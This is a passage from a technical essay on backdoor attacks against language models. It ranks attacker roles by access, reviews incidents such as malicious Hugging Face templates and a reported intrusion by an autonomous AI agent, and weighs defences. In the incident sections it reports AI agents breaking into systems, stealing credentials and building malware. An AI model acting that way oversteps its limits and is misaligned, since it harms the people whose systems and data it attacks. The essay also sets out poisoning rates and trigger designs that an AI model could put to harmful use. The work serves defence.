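Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, split a language model with a billion parameters into four consecutive blocks of layers, each held by a different party. The attacker held the second block and saw only the numbers passing between blocks, not the training text or the model's answers. They prepared a harmful version of their block in advance, then added its difference from the original a little at a time while the other parties trained honestly. The finished model complied with 94% of unsafe requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without the attack. After further safety training, it still complied with more than 60%. When the attacker added the whole difference at the start, safety training removed the backdoor, so its survival depended on the attacker being present throughout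 the run as well as having access to the weights.

### Scoring the roles on separate axes

The alternative to a ladder is to score each kind of access separately, as researchers who analyse security protocols often do. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes work that builds threat models out of small capabilities, such as phishing someone or putting malware on their device, and orders them by which capabilities they include. If two threat models each include a capability the other lacks, neither ranks above the other. In machine learning, *Technical Report* (2018) introduced the FAIL model, which rates an attacker's knowledge and control along four dimensions.

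Nine axes cover the differences between attackers that matter most for backdoors. Five concern how the model is made: data, labels, code, randomness and weights. A sixth, runtime, covers conversion, settings and the server. The other three are whether the attacker can deliver the trigger, what they know about the model and data, and whether they can see if the backdoor works.

Trigger delivery should be a separate axis because planting a backdoor may achieve nothing without it. In an example from *Threat Modeling for AI*, an attacker who has backdoored a filter for offensive advertisements still has to buy advertising space. A federated participant can sometimes avoid this by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model label cars with racing stripes as birds, so anyone who photographed such a car would set off the backdoor.

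In the table, 0 means the role gives no direct access, 1 means partial access and 2 means full or nearly full access. The scores are judgements about a typical holder of each role. "Weights" refers to the shared or published model, so an operator's ability to replace a copy on their own server counts as "runtime" access.

| Role | Data | Labels | Code | Randomness | Weights | Runtime | Trigger delivery | Knowledge | Seeing results |
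| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data contributor who sets labels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset curator | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training-code author | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full trainer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight holder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment operator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
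| Federated participant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026), which scores attackers on an AI agent along five axes, ranks one attacker above another only if the first scores at least as high on every axis. By that rule, the full trainer ranks above every other role except the operator, and the curator and the federated participant each rank above the contributor. The other 14 of the 21 possible pairs, including all six that involve the operator, have no order.

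The same paper also adds the scores into a weighted total, which always produces a ranking. With equal weights, the operator and the federated participant tie at 7, although they have almost nothing in common. Doubling the weight of runtime puts the operator ahead by 9 to 7, while doubling the weights of data and labels instead puts the participant ahead by the same margin. A company can reasonably choose weights that reflect its own system, but the resulting order depends partly on the company's priorities.

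The separate scores also have limits, because attackers with equal scores can have quite different access. The attacker who held one block of a language model would get 1 for weights, like the federated participant, but the first controls a few layers completely while the second slightly influences all of them. *SENTINEL* (2026) reports that defences designed for participants who divide up the data fail when participants divide up the model, although it tested attacks that disrupt training rather than backdoors.

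The axes also leave out how many models a backdoor reaches and how long it lasts. The full trainer scores at least as high as the code author on every axis, but a code author who makes a malicious change to a popular library could affect far more companies. Even when the scores rank one attacker above another, a defender should run the containment test before relying on that ranking.

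## Judging how realistic each tier is: practice and documented incidents

Access scores don't show how often attackers get each kind of access or what they do with it. Researchers have disagreed about this for years, mostly about whether someone who controls the whole training process would ever plant a backdoor.

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, call the malicious training provider unrealistic. They argue that few organisations outsource their training, and that a provider who planted a backdoor would irreparably harm its own reputation. An outsider could get the same access only through "a catastrophic failure of operational security". They consider a malicious data contributor much more plausible, because anyone can add to a database that many people build together.

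Their defence relies on that judgement. The developer records who supplied each picture, trains a separate classifier on each contributor's labels and lets the classifiers vote. On German traffic signs with a trigger, an ordinary network classified 0.48% correctly and the voting classifiers 97.59%. But a dishonest trainer would control the vote, and a contributor who opened enough accounts might outvote the others.

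Goldwasser and colleagues assumed the opposite, that people delegate training because it is expensive and difficult. Few companies hire a trainer in the way Dawson and colleagues had in mind, but many now use a model that somebody else trained. The company with the coding assistant, for example, depends on a full trainer even though it never outsourced anything. Because a few firms train the largest models, one dishonest trainer could affect a huge number of users.

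The argument about reputation is a good one for a well-known firm, but it depends on the chance of getting caught. If a firm would lose $1 billion should customers discover a backdoor, and the chance of discovery is one in a thousand, the expected loss is only $1 million. The argument also assumes that the firm itself makes the decision. An employee acting alone has much less to lose than the employer, and an intruder or an anonymous uploader has no reputation at stake. Dawson and colleagues are probably right that few established providers would adopt backdoors as company policy, but that doesn't justify leaving the full trainer out of a ranking.

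### What practitioners report

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Some had experienced poisoning or had seen attackers fool a model with altered inputs. Ordinary security problems, such as botnets and stolen resources, were more common and seemed to worry them more. The paper also cites earlier interviews with 28 organisations, which worried about poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

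These answers don't show that anyone had encountered a backdoor, because the survey treats backdoors as one type of poisoning. Participants could also report only the attacks they noticed, and just 28.7% said they knew about attacks on machine learning.

A second survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), asked 271 practitioners what attackers can reach. It distinguished access limited to a company and its clients from access open to anyone. Companies often restricted access to their training data and models. The paper concludes that backdoor attacks are relevant in practice, but that published studies assume attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the data. It gives the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, less than most academic attacks require.

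That criticism is fair to BadNets, whose poisoning rates started at a tenth of the training set, but less fair to later attacks. The 25 correctly labelled images that Zeng and colleagues poisoned were 0.05% of CIFAR-10, and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a far smaller share of their largest model's training text. An attacker who can alter 1% of the data may therefore have more than enough, at least for a simple backdoor.

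The 2023 survey recruited people through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so its participants may not be typical. Its evidence about public access is only initial, and Grosse and colleagues say that companies may be vulnerable in other ways. Both surveys predate the spread of coding agents, which can run a model's bad answer as a command on somebody's computer.

### Contributors and curators in practice

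Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of outsiders corrupting a system by supplying it with text. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed, so they required no learning. Tay is good evidence that strangers will abuse an open channel, but it isn't an example of a backdoor, because the misbehaviour was public and had no secret trigger.

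A claim from 2025 comes closer. Users reported that a new chatbot dropped its safeguards when they named a well-known jailbreaker, someone who publishes prompts that get around a model's safety training. The model may have been trained on many of those prompts from the web and learned to associate the name with compliance. That would be a learned trigger, even if nobody planted it deliberately. But this explanation is unproved, and if the chatbot could search the web, it might have looked up the prompts instead.

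There is no publicly confirmed case of a contributor or curator planting a working backdoor in someone else's production model. The absence of cases is less reassuring for curators, because a developer who finds a badly chosen dataset has little reason to suspect that the choice was deliberately bad.

### Attacks on training code

Attackers have repeatedly reached the code that developers use to train models. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public package index under the same name as a component of PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training neural networks. For several days, people who installed PyTorch's experimental daily version on Linux could get the malicious package, which stole files and other information from their machines.

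In December 2024, attackers compromised the release process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, and published versions that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The malicious code was in the released packages but not in the public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it.

In both cases, the attackers could run code on machines used to train models. They could in principle have altered the loss, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack, but they are known only to have stolen information and computing power. These incidents support rating this access as highly realistic, but they don't show that anyone has used it to plant a backdoor.

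An insider case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is more relevant because the target was the training itself. ByteDance said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It denied that its commercial models were affected and called reports of the damage exaggerated. By ByteDance's account, this was sabotage, which makes training fail, rather than an attempt to hide a behaviour in a working model. The case still answers part of Dawson and colleagues' argument, because a junior employee with ordinary access to the systems was willing to interfere with a training run despite the risk to everyone's reputation.

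### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Someone who broke into Hugging Face could become a weight holder for a very large number of models. In July 2026 an intruder got part of the way to that level of access. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the site's data processing and ran code on one of its machines. The attacker then stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agent was a model OpenAI was testing.

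Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models, public datasets or Spaces, the applications it hosts. It made a stronger claim about its container images and published packages, which it said it had verified as clean. The attacker gained access to a limited set of internal datasets. When the company published its account on 16 July, it was still investigating whether the intrusion had affected any customer data.

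The incident shows that an attacker can move from one tier to a higher one, although it isn't a known case of altered weights. The attacker started with a dataset, as a data contributor does, and used ordinary hacking to gain much wider access. The attack targeted the computer that processed the dataset, whereas the poisoned examples in earlier studies have no effect until a model learns from them. A developer who rates contributors only by what a model might learn from their data would have overlooked this risk.

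A checksum might not have helped if the attacker had replaced a popular model, because someone who controls a download site may be able to change both the file and the checksum posted with it.

### Malicious uploads in 2026

Uploading a file to Hugging Face is far easier than breaking into the site. In May 2026 someone posted a repository there with a description copied almost word for word from a genuine OpenAI model, and added a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy had more than 200,000 listed downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but warns that someone may have inflated the count.

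An attack on 24 November had even less to do with what a model learns. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog, which attributes the attack to an AI agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent uploaded a fake language model containing a program that stole credentials, then tested the program on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second fake model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The person directing the agent has not been identified.

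Two days later, a researcher scanned the whole site and found five more malicious repositories. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) traces them to two accounts that used quite different methods.

An account called Mir2k hid a Windows trojan at the end of two model files, in a region that programs for running models ignore. It uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates. On 26 November it changed the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that unpacked and started the trojan. Loading the model did not start the trojan; the user had to run the command. The trojan stole saved passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Because the command appeared in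 every answer, this was malware delivered through a model, not a backdoor.

The other account, timdedid, used a trigger. When a user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted an instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. This meets the definition of a backdoor, even though it was not trained into the weights. Fogel and colleagues had already demonstrated the same attack, but this version was in a file that anyone could download. The trigger was crude, because such a common phrase would set off the attack for testers as well as victims. KIberblick points out that success also depended on whether the model obeyed and whether the agent had permission to run the command. Nobody has recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

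All five repositories advertised models without the usual safety restrictions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 such models in July. Most of their makers presumably do exactly what they advertise. But the models are popular, so users routinely accept weights that a stranger has altered.

A malware report can mention Hugging Face without a model being involved. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes attackers who used the site to distribute malware and store stolen data, much as they might have used any other file host.

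### Unauthorised changes by an operator

In 2025, xAI twice blamed changes made without approval for odd behaviour by its chatbot Grok. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Both changes altered the system prompt, so whoever made them had a deployment operator's access and needed no knowledge of machine learning.

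Neither change was a backdoor in the strict sense, because neither relied on a secret trigger, which is also why users noticed them. An instruction that took effect only after a rare phrase would have required the same access but been much harder for users to spot. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders read the official instructions but doesn't prove that the running system uses them.

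### The record by tier

The table has separate categories for malicious software, researchers' demonstrations, and backdoors that a model learned. The last column lists real interference that fits none of these categories.

| Tier | Confirmed learned backdoor in real use | Malware in a model, dataset or library | Researchers' demonstration | Other real interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
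| Data contributor | None; the jailbreaker's name is an unproved case | Dataset that ran code at Hugging Face (2026) | Gibberish after a phrase, from 250 documents | Tay (2016) |
| Dataset curator | None | None known | Hidden preference switched on by a passphrase | None known |
| Training-code author | None | PyTorch (2022), Ultralytics (2024) | Backdoor added through the loss | ByteDance intern (2024) |
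| Full trainer | None | None known | Sleeper Agents | None known |
| Weight holder | None | Fake OpenAI model, JFrog's case and Mir2k (all 2026) | Extra line in Linux kernel patches | Openly altered models with safety training removed |
| Deployment operator | None | Template that told agents to run a script (timdedid, 2026) | Template backdoors in 18 models | Grok's system prompt (2025) |

The placement of some incidents is debatable. Mir2k and timdedid each controlled a downloadable file, as a weight holder does, but timdedid's trigger worked through the template, which belongs to the deployment stage. The ByteDance intern had some of a full trainer's access. Moving these incidents to other tiers would not change the second column.

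Some researchers' demonstrations also look like attacks. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that Hugging Face's security checks had missed, and says that one looked like a proof of concept. Counting every alarming file as an attack would therefore exaggerate the number of attackers.

### Working out a base rate

Düzgün's scan allows a rough calculation of how common malicious uploads are. On 26 November it covered 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five that were malicious:

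$$\frac{5}{3{,}273{,}389}\approx 0.0000015$$

That is about one in 655,000. Many of those repositories could not have contained this attack, however, because the scan was looking for tampering in GGUF files and chat templates. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files. Among those, the rate was

$$\frac{5}{226{,}310}\approx 0.000022$$

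or about one in 45,000. This is the more useful figure for someone who downloads a GGUF model at random, though hardly anyone does. A company that goes to the developer's official page faces a lower risk, and someone who searches for "uncensored" models from new accounts faces a higher one.

Other scans produced very different rates because they counted different things:

| Scan | What it counted | Models examined | Models flagged | Rate |
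| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Düzgün, all repositories | Malicious templates and hidden programs | 3,273,389 | 5 | 1 in 655,000 |
| Düzgün, GGUF only | The same | 226,310 | 5 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Earlier GGUF scan | Dangerous templates | Over 116,000 | 1 | About 1 in 116,000 |
| Protect AI | Anything unsafe or suspicious | Over 4 million | 51,700 | About 1 in 77 |

The one dangerous template in the earlier scan, which Ecosyste.ms lists, was a security researcher's own exploit, so that scan found no real attacker. About 70 other models looked suspicious at first. Protect AI's rate, based on figures from The Next Web (2026), is more than 8,000 times Düzgün's, mainly because a model file can contain a risky feature that nobody has used maliciously. Readers who see only one of these rates, without a definition, could conclude that the same website is almost perfectly safe or badly infected,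 depending on which rate they see.

The 2,428 downloads also need care. They are not 2,428 victims, despite the headline of Düzgün's own article, because one person can download a file several times and many people never run what they download. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Account | Downloads | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
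| Mir2k, first model | 1,488 | 61% |
| Mir2k, second model | 458 | 19% |
| timdedid, three identical models | 482 | 20% |

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction to start it. The count of 1,946 Mir2k downloads ended on 27 November, so only those from the last day or so could have included the working attack, and nobody knows how many computers it infected.

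The download counts also can't be used to calculate a risk per download, because that would require the whole site's total downloads over the same period. They do show that the number of repositories can be a very poor measure of exposure. If its listed count was genuine, the fake OpenAI model in May, a single repository, had more than 80 times as many downloads as all five November repositories combined.

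### What the scan could not see

The scan covered only one site at one point in time. JFrog's attacker had uploaded its fake models two days earlier, but Hugging Face had already disabled them, so they don't appear in the total. A check of the templates on 25 November would have missed both Mir2k models, because their templates were still clean. After Hugging Face had disabled timdedid's original files, KIberblick found one of them still available on another site, Ollama, on 29 November, with 173 downloads.

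More importantly, the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, so it didn't test how the models behave. Templates suit this method because most models share them. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* counted only around 2,600 models with distinct templates among the more than 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026. The scan's result is therefore decent evidence that obviously malicious templates were rare on the day it ran.

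The scan provides no evidence about backdoors in the weights. If someone had uploaded one of Mada's models, which add an unwanted line to Linux kernel code, the scan would have passed it. Düzgün's cleaning tool would also have preserved the backdoor, because it rebuilds a file without changing the weights. That design is right for removing a hidden program, but a user could easily mistake a rebuilt file for a safe model.

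Scanners also miss some ordinary malware. *Models Are Codes* (2024) explains that the common tools look for particular libraries and function calls instead of analysing what the code does, so they can miss attacks and raise false alarms. ReversingLabs found malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed because it couldn't handle the way their files were damaged. Antivirus software raised no alert on Mir2k's files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 GB, which excludes many language models.

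### Why silence is weak evidence

The absence of a confirmed learned backdoor tells a defender something only if somebody would probably have found one. Suppose there are $n$ such backdoors in public models, and each has an independent chance $d$ of discovery and publication. The chance that the public record contains none is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If detection were good, with $d=0.5$, five backdoors would all go unnoticed only about 3% of the time, so an empty record would be strong evidence that there were fewer than five. If $d=0.01$, fifty backdoors would all go unnoticed about 60% of the time, and it would take about 345 to bring that down to 3%, so an empty record would be consistent with almost no backdoors or with hundreds.

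Nobody has measured $d$ for real attacks, but it is probably low. A well-chosen trigger almost never appears by accident. If it does, the result may look like an ordinary mistake, especially when the hidden behaviour is slightly insecure code. Detectors that do well in published tests were usually trained on similar attacks, and most users never run one. A company that finds a backdoor in its own model may prefer to fix it quietly. These reasons apply most strongly to the full trainer, because outsiders usually have no clean original to compare the model with.

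There is better evidence that learned backdoors are uncommon among criminals who want quick money. The attackers behind PyTorch's malicious package, the Ultralytics miner and the 2026 uploads could have tampered with models or the machines that train them, but they chose to steal passwords or wallets or to mine cryptocurrency. Those methods work on the first victim and don't require delivering a trigger later. Kobie's report that Microsoft had not seen its weight-editing technique in use fits this pattern.

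That evidence is much less informative about an attacker with one valuable target, such as a spy who wants access to a particular company's code. Such an attacker can wait, can choose a trigger that only the target will use, and has no reason to infect thousands of computers. The documented incidents are mostly conspicuous ones, since people easily notice an unexplained program or a chatbot that keeps bringing up one subject.

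A defender who has to assign ratings now therefore needs to record how often attackers have obtained each tier of access separately from how often they have used it to plant a learned backdoor. Real incidents justify a high access rating for training-code authors, weight holders and deployment operators. Data contributors also warrant a high rating because anyone can publish a web page, although getting enough poisoned data into a particular model is harder. There are no known attacks by curators or full trainers to count, so their rating has to rest on how many people have that access and what checks are placed on them. For the use of learned backdoors, "unknown" is more accurate than "low" at every tier.

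## Turning the ranking into checks: a worked example

The company with the coding assistant needs to download, fine-tune, quantize and serve a model, and it has limited time for security. Suppose the model has 13 billion parameters, the public collection holds a million questions and answers, and the finished assistant can run commands on staff computers.

The company should first list everyone who can change something, then write down a check for each person and what could still go wrong if that check passes.

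| Who | What they can change | Check | What a pass leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's developer, and whoever supplied or chose its data | The original weights | Tests and backdoor scans | Any backdoor the tests don't set off |
| Whoever controls the download page | The downloaded file | The developer's signature | Theft of the signing key |
| Strangers who wrote the questions and answers | Some fine-tuning examples | Source records and an audit | Poison the audit misses |
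| Whoever assembled the collection | Which examples it contains | Comparison with the raw posts, if they still exist | A biased selection rule |
| Authors of the training libraries and script | Loss, data loader, architecture | Code review | A change the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Engineers who run the fine-tuning | Everything in that round | A colleague repeats the run | Collusion |
| Authors of the conversion tool | The quantized file | A second conversion with a clean copy of the tool | An attack already prepared in the weights |
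| Engineers who serve the model | Template, system prompt, weights in memory | Review of settings, prompt logs | Changes after the review |

### Data

The company should record which account wrote each post and when. It can then limit how much any one account contributes. With a cap of ten posts per account, an attacker would need at least 25 accounts to get 250 poisoned documents into the collection. The company still couldn't tell from these records whether a post's author was honest.

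Reading a random sample is less effective than it sounds. If 250 of the million documents contain poison and the company reads 1,000, the chance that it sees at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000}\approx 22\%$$

An audit would have to cover about 11,900 samples to raise the chance of including a poisoned one to 95%. Code models may need even less poison. Mada cites a 2025 study that planted a working backdoor with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. An audit of 1,000 samples would have only about a 4% chance of including any of those 20, and reaching 95% would take about 62,600 samples.

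These figures also assume that the reader recognises poison on sight. If they recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read, the 22% chance of detection falls to 12%. A clean audit of 1,000 documents is good evidence only against poisoning on a much larger scale. Even if the collection contained 3,000 poisoned documents, the sample would include none of them about 5% of the time. The company would do better to have a language model read all million documents and have people read the ones it flags.

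### Code and dependencies

A code review should cover the packages the company actually installs, because the Ultralytics attackers put malicious code in the released package and not in the public source. The company should pin the exact version of every package and review the changes before accepting a new one. It can also run the loss function on a small batch whose correct loss it has calculated separately. A blind backdoor that added its own terms would produce a different loss, unless the code recognised the test.

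A passing review means that the reviewer found nothing wrong in the versions they read. It provides no evidence about the data or later releases. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole cloud credentials as soon as Python started. A company that updated automatically would have had no chance to review them.

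### Signatures and trusted copies

The developer signs a hash of the model file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved this file. An intruder who takes over the download page can replace a posted hash but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

A signature proves where a model came from, but it is still valid if the developer planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages. It also fails if an attacker gets into the signing system. Bansal's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via Poisoned Microsoft Packages* describes malware in 73 packages that abused a legitimate process for issuing provenance attestations, which are signed statements of how and where someone built a package. Bansal gives only a short summary, but the weakness is general.

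A trusted copy lets the company detect changes made after the developer finished the model. It can compare its download with the developer's release, and its quantized file with one that a second engineer makes on another machine. Neither comparison works for a model that is supposed to differ from the release. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. The same edit could add a backdoor, and a hash wouldn't reveal it, because the file's hash would differ from the release's either way.

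### Tests on the version that staff will use

The company should test the quantized model, with its final template and system prompt, on the hardware that will serve it. Even these tests are unlikely to set off a secret trigger, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also describes. The company can also run a backdoor scanner, but a clean result does not rule out a backdoor.

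The hardware matters because identical files can behave differently on different machines. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a model that received a greeting through a coding agent. On a Mac, the agent opened the calculator, while on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, it only replied politely, even though the weight files had the same hash. The Mac's software turned certain tiny numbers into zero, the A100 kept them, and the researchers had trained the model so that this difference decided whether it asked to run a command. This is a security firm's account of its own demonstration, but the difference in arithmetic is easy to check. In one test of 4,096 multiplications, the Mac returned zero for all of them and the A100 got them all right.

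The company needs to check the template again at every download, because an uploader can change it later, as with the Mir2k models that Düzgün found. It should pin the exact revision it approved, as it does for code.

Weights can also change after loading. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) shows a malicious Python module rewriting a model's weights in the graphics processor's memory, which a check of the stored file would miss. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for a vendor that sells a detector for this. The company can get some protection without buying a detector by reviewing the serving software as carefully as the training code.

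### What to deal with first

After these checks, the company can rank what remains by how much harm an attacker could do and how easily they could get the access:

1. Training and serving libraries. Attackers have repeatedly got into popular packages, and malicious code in one can steal credentials as well as alter the model.
2. Strangers' questions and answers. Anyone can post, and a small amount of poison would probably pass the audit.
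3. The downloaded model. Few people had enough access to its training to plant a backdoor directly, but the company has no good way to rule one out.
4. The company's own engineers. They can change almost everything, but there are few of them and colleagues can repeat their work.
5. The collection's curator. The access is valuable, but only a handful of people have it.
6. The download page. With a valid signature on the file, an attacker would also need the developer's key.

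This order is a judgement about one company. A defence contractor has more to fear from spies than from thieves, so it might put the downloaded model and its own engineers at the top.

The company can reduce the harm from several of these by cutting the assistant off from the internet and requiring a person to approve each command. Neither measure limits what a malicious library can do, because the library runs as an ordinary program outside the assistant's restrictions.

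### Verifying the training

Some backdoors are provably undetectable in the finished model, so a customer may want evidence of how the trainer made the model. If the company hired a cloud provider to do the fine-tuning, the provider could supply a zero-knowledge proof that each training step used the agreed data, code and starting weights.

Proving a fine-tuning run is now fast enough to consider for a small job. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps would therefore need 34 to 69 hours of proving on one data-centre processor. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, or 5 to 9 hours for the same number of steps. But that system used several processors, and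 Xia and colleagues list its model size as not reported, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Checking the final proof takes about a fifth of a second on a laptop. The 1,000-fold overhead makes this method impractical for proving the pretraining of a large model.

A cheaper alternative is for an auditor to repeat the training. Different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make two honest runs produce different weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, solve this by training at higher precision than the model needs and rounding the results. The trainer records which way it rounded the close cases so that the auditor can do the same. Both sides keep hashes of the weights during training. If the final hashes differ, they find the first disagreement by repeatedly halving the interval,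 which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 saved steps. The audit requires roughly as much computation as the original training run, and Srivastava and colleagues tested the method only on models with at most 117 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the company's model.

The provider could also train inside trusted hardware, which isolates the computation and signs a statement of what it ran. This is faster than a cryptographic proof, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker, and an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor can forge the statement.

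With any of these methods, the company also has to secure the random numbers. It can supply them itself or have several servers draw them jointly. Otherwise, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer prove it drew them properly. In a joint draw, each server locks in a secret random number before seeing the others', then all the servers reveal and combine their numbers. One honest server is enough, as long as the others can't back out after seeing its number.

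Verification detects only departures from the agreed training procedure. If the agreed data contains poison, or the agreed library has a backdoor in its loss, the proof will be valid even though the model is backdoored. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a narrower guarantee that takes less computation to prove. The trainer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the parts of the computation that the method covers took 131 seconds. Committing first stops the trainer from tuning the model to the test, but the training steps remain unproved, and a backdoored model would pass as long as none of the texts contained its trigger.

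### Adding noise to inputs

A user can also try to make triggers stop working. Instead of running a model $h$ on the input $x$ alone, the user runs it on several slightly altered copies and averages the answers:

$$\tilde h(x)=\text{average of } h(x+\sigma z)\text{ over random noise } z$$

$\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If a trigger changes the input by much less than $\sigma$, the copies made with and without it are nearly the same, and so are the averages. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a fixed number of extra runs per input is enough.

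The method assumes that the correct answer changes smoothly with the input and that the user knows roughly how large a trigger can be. More noise stops larger triggers but makes the model less accurate. A trainer who knows $\sigma$ can design a larger trigger, or build the signature backdoor with an error-correcting code so that it survives the noise.

A more basic objection, from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, is that a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on every input near a chosen one. In their example, a tax authority buys a model to flag suspicious filings, but the seller has made it approve any filing from people on a secret list. Averaging the model's answers over small changes to a suspicious filing from one of these people would also give the wrong answer. The 2022 proof still holds, because it guarantees only that a small change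 won't flip the answer.

Noise is a reasonable precaution for pictures or sensor readings. A coding assistant reads text, which has no obvious equivalent of a slight blur.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose a different defence, which they compare to washing hands, because soap removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. Their method works out the answer to a suspicious input using only the model's answers to other inputs, which are chosen at random so that the attacker can't have prepared for them.

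Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the results, which cancels $u$. All three calculations are right together at least about 55% of the time, so the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly correct.

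For a model that predicts a number, suppose that the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The user picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, asks the model about both, and extends the line through its answers. They repeat this many times and take the median. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs $n$, and the user needs no labelled data. However, the model has to be very accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$, the basic version needs errors no larger than

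$$\frac{\delta}{20n}$$

For a house-price model with 100 inputs and a tolerance of $10,000, that is $5, and no real housing market follows a straight line that closely. A second version, which assumes the errors in the true data are harmless noise, loses less accuracy. Another handles polynomials but loses much more accuracy.

For some yes-or-no tasks, including any that a shallow decision tree could do, the user can replace the whole model. They query the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimate the importance of each combination from fresh data they trust, so the attacker's choices don't affect the result.

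All these guarantees depend on the task having a known, simple structure, and the basic ones also assume that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over their range. The model itself only has to be accurate, which the user can measure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether the guarantees would hold for broader kinds of real data. Nobody has shown that writing code has a suitable structure, and a request for code rarely has one right answer.

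Attempts to switch off backdoors in language models have so far had no such guarantee. Harabor and colleagues tried it on 16 models by steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it runs. Vectors made from general questions about hidden behaviour worked no better than random ones. A vector made from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could block it instead. For the downloaded model, restricting what the assistant can do is still the company's most dependable defence.

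### Testing against one tier and claiming them all

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoors planted by poisoning training data and 10% of those planted by editing weights. If the seller tests it on 95 models with the first kind of backdoor and 5 with the second, the scanner will catch about 86% overall. An attacker who knows this will edit the weights, and the chance of catching that attacker is 10%.

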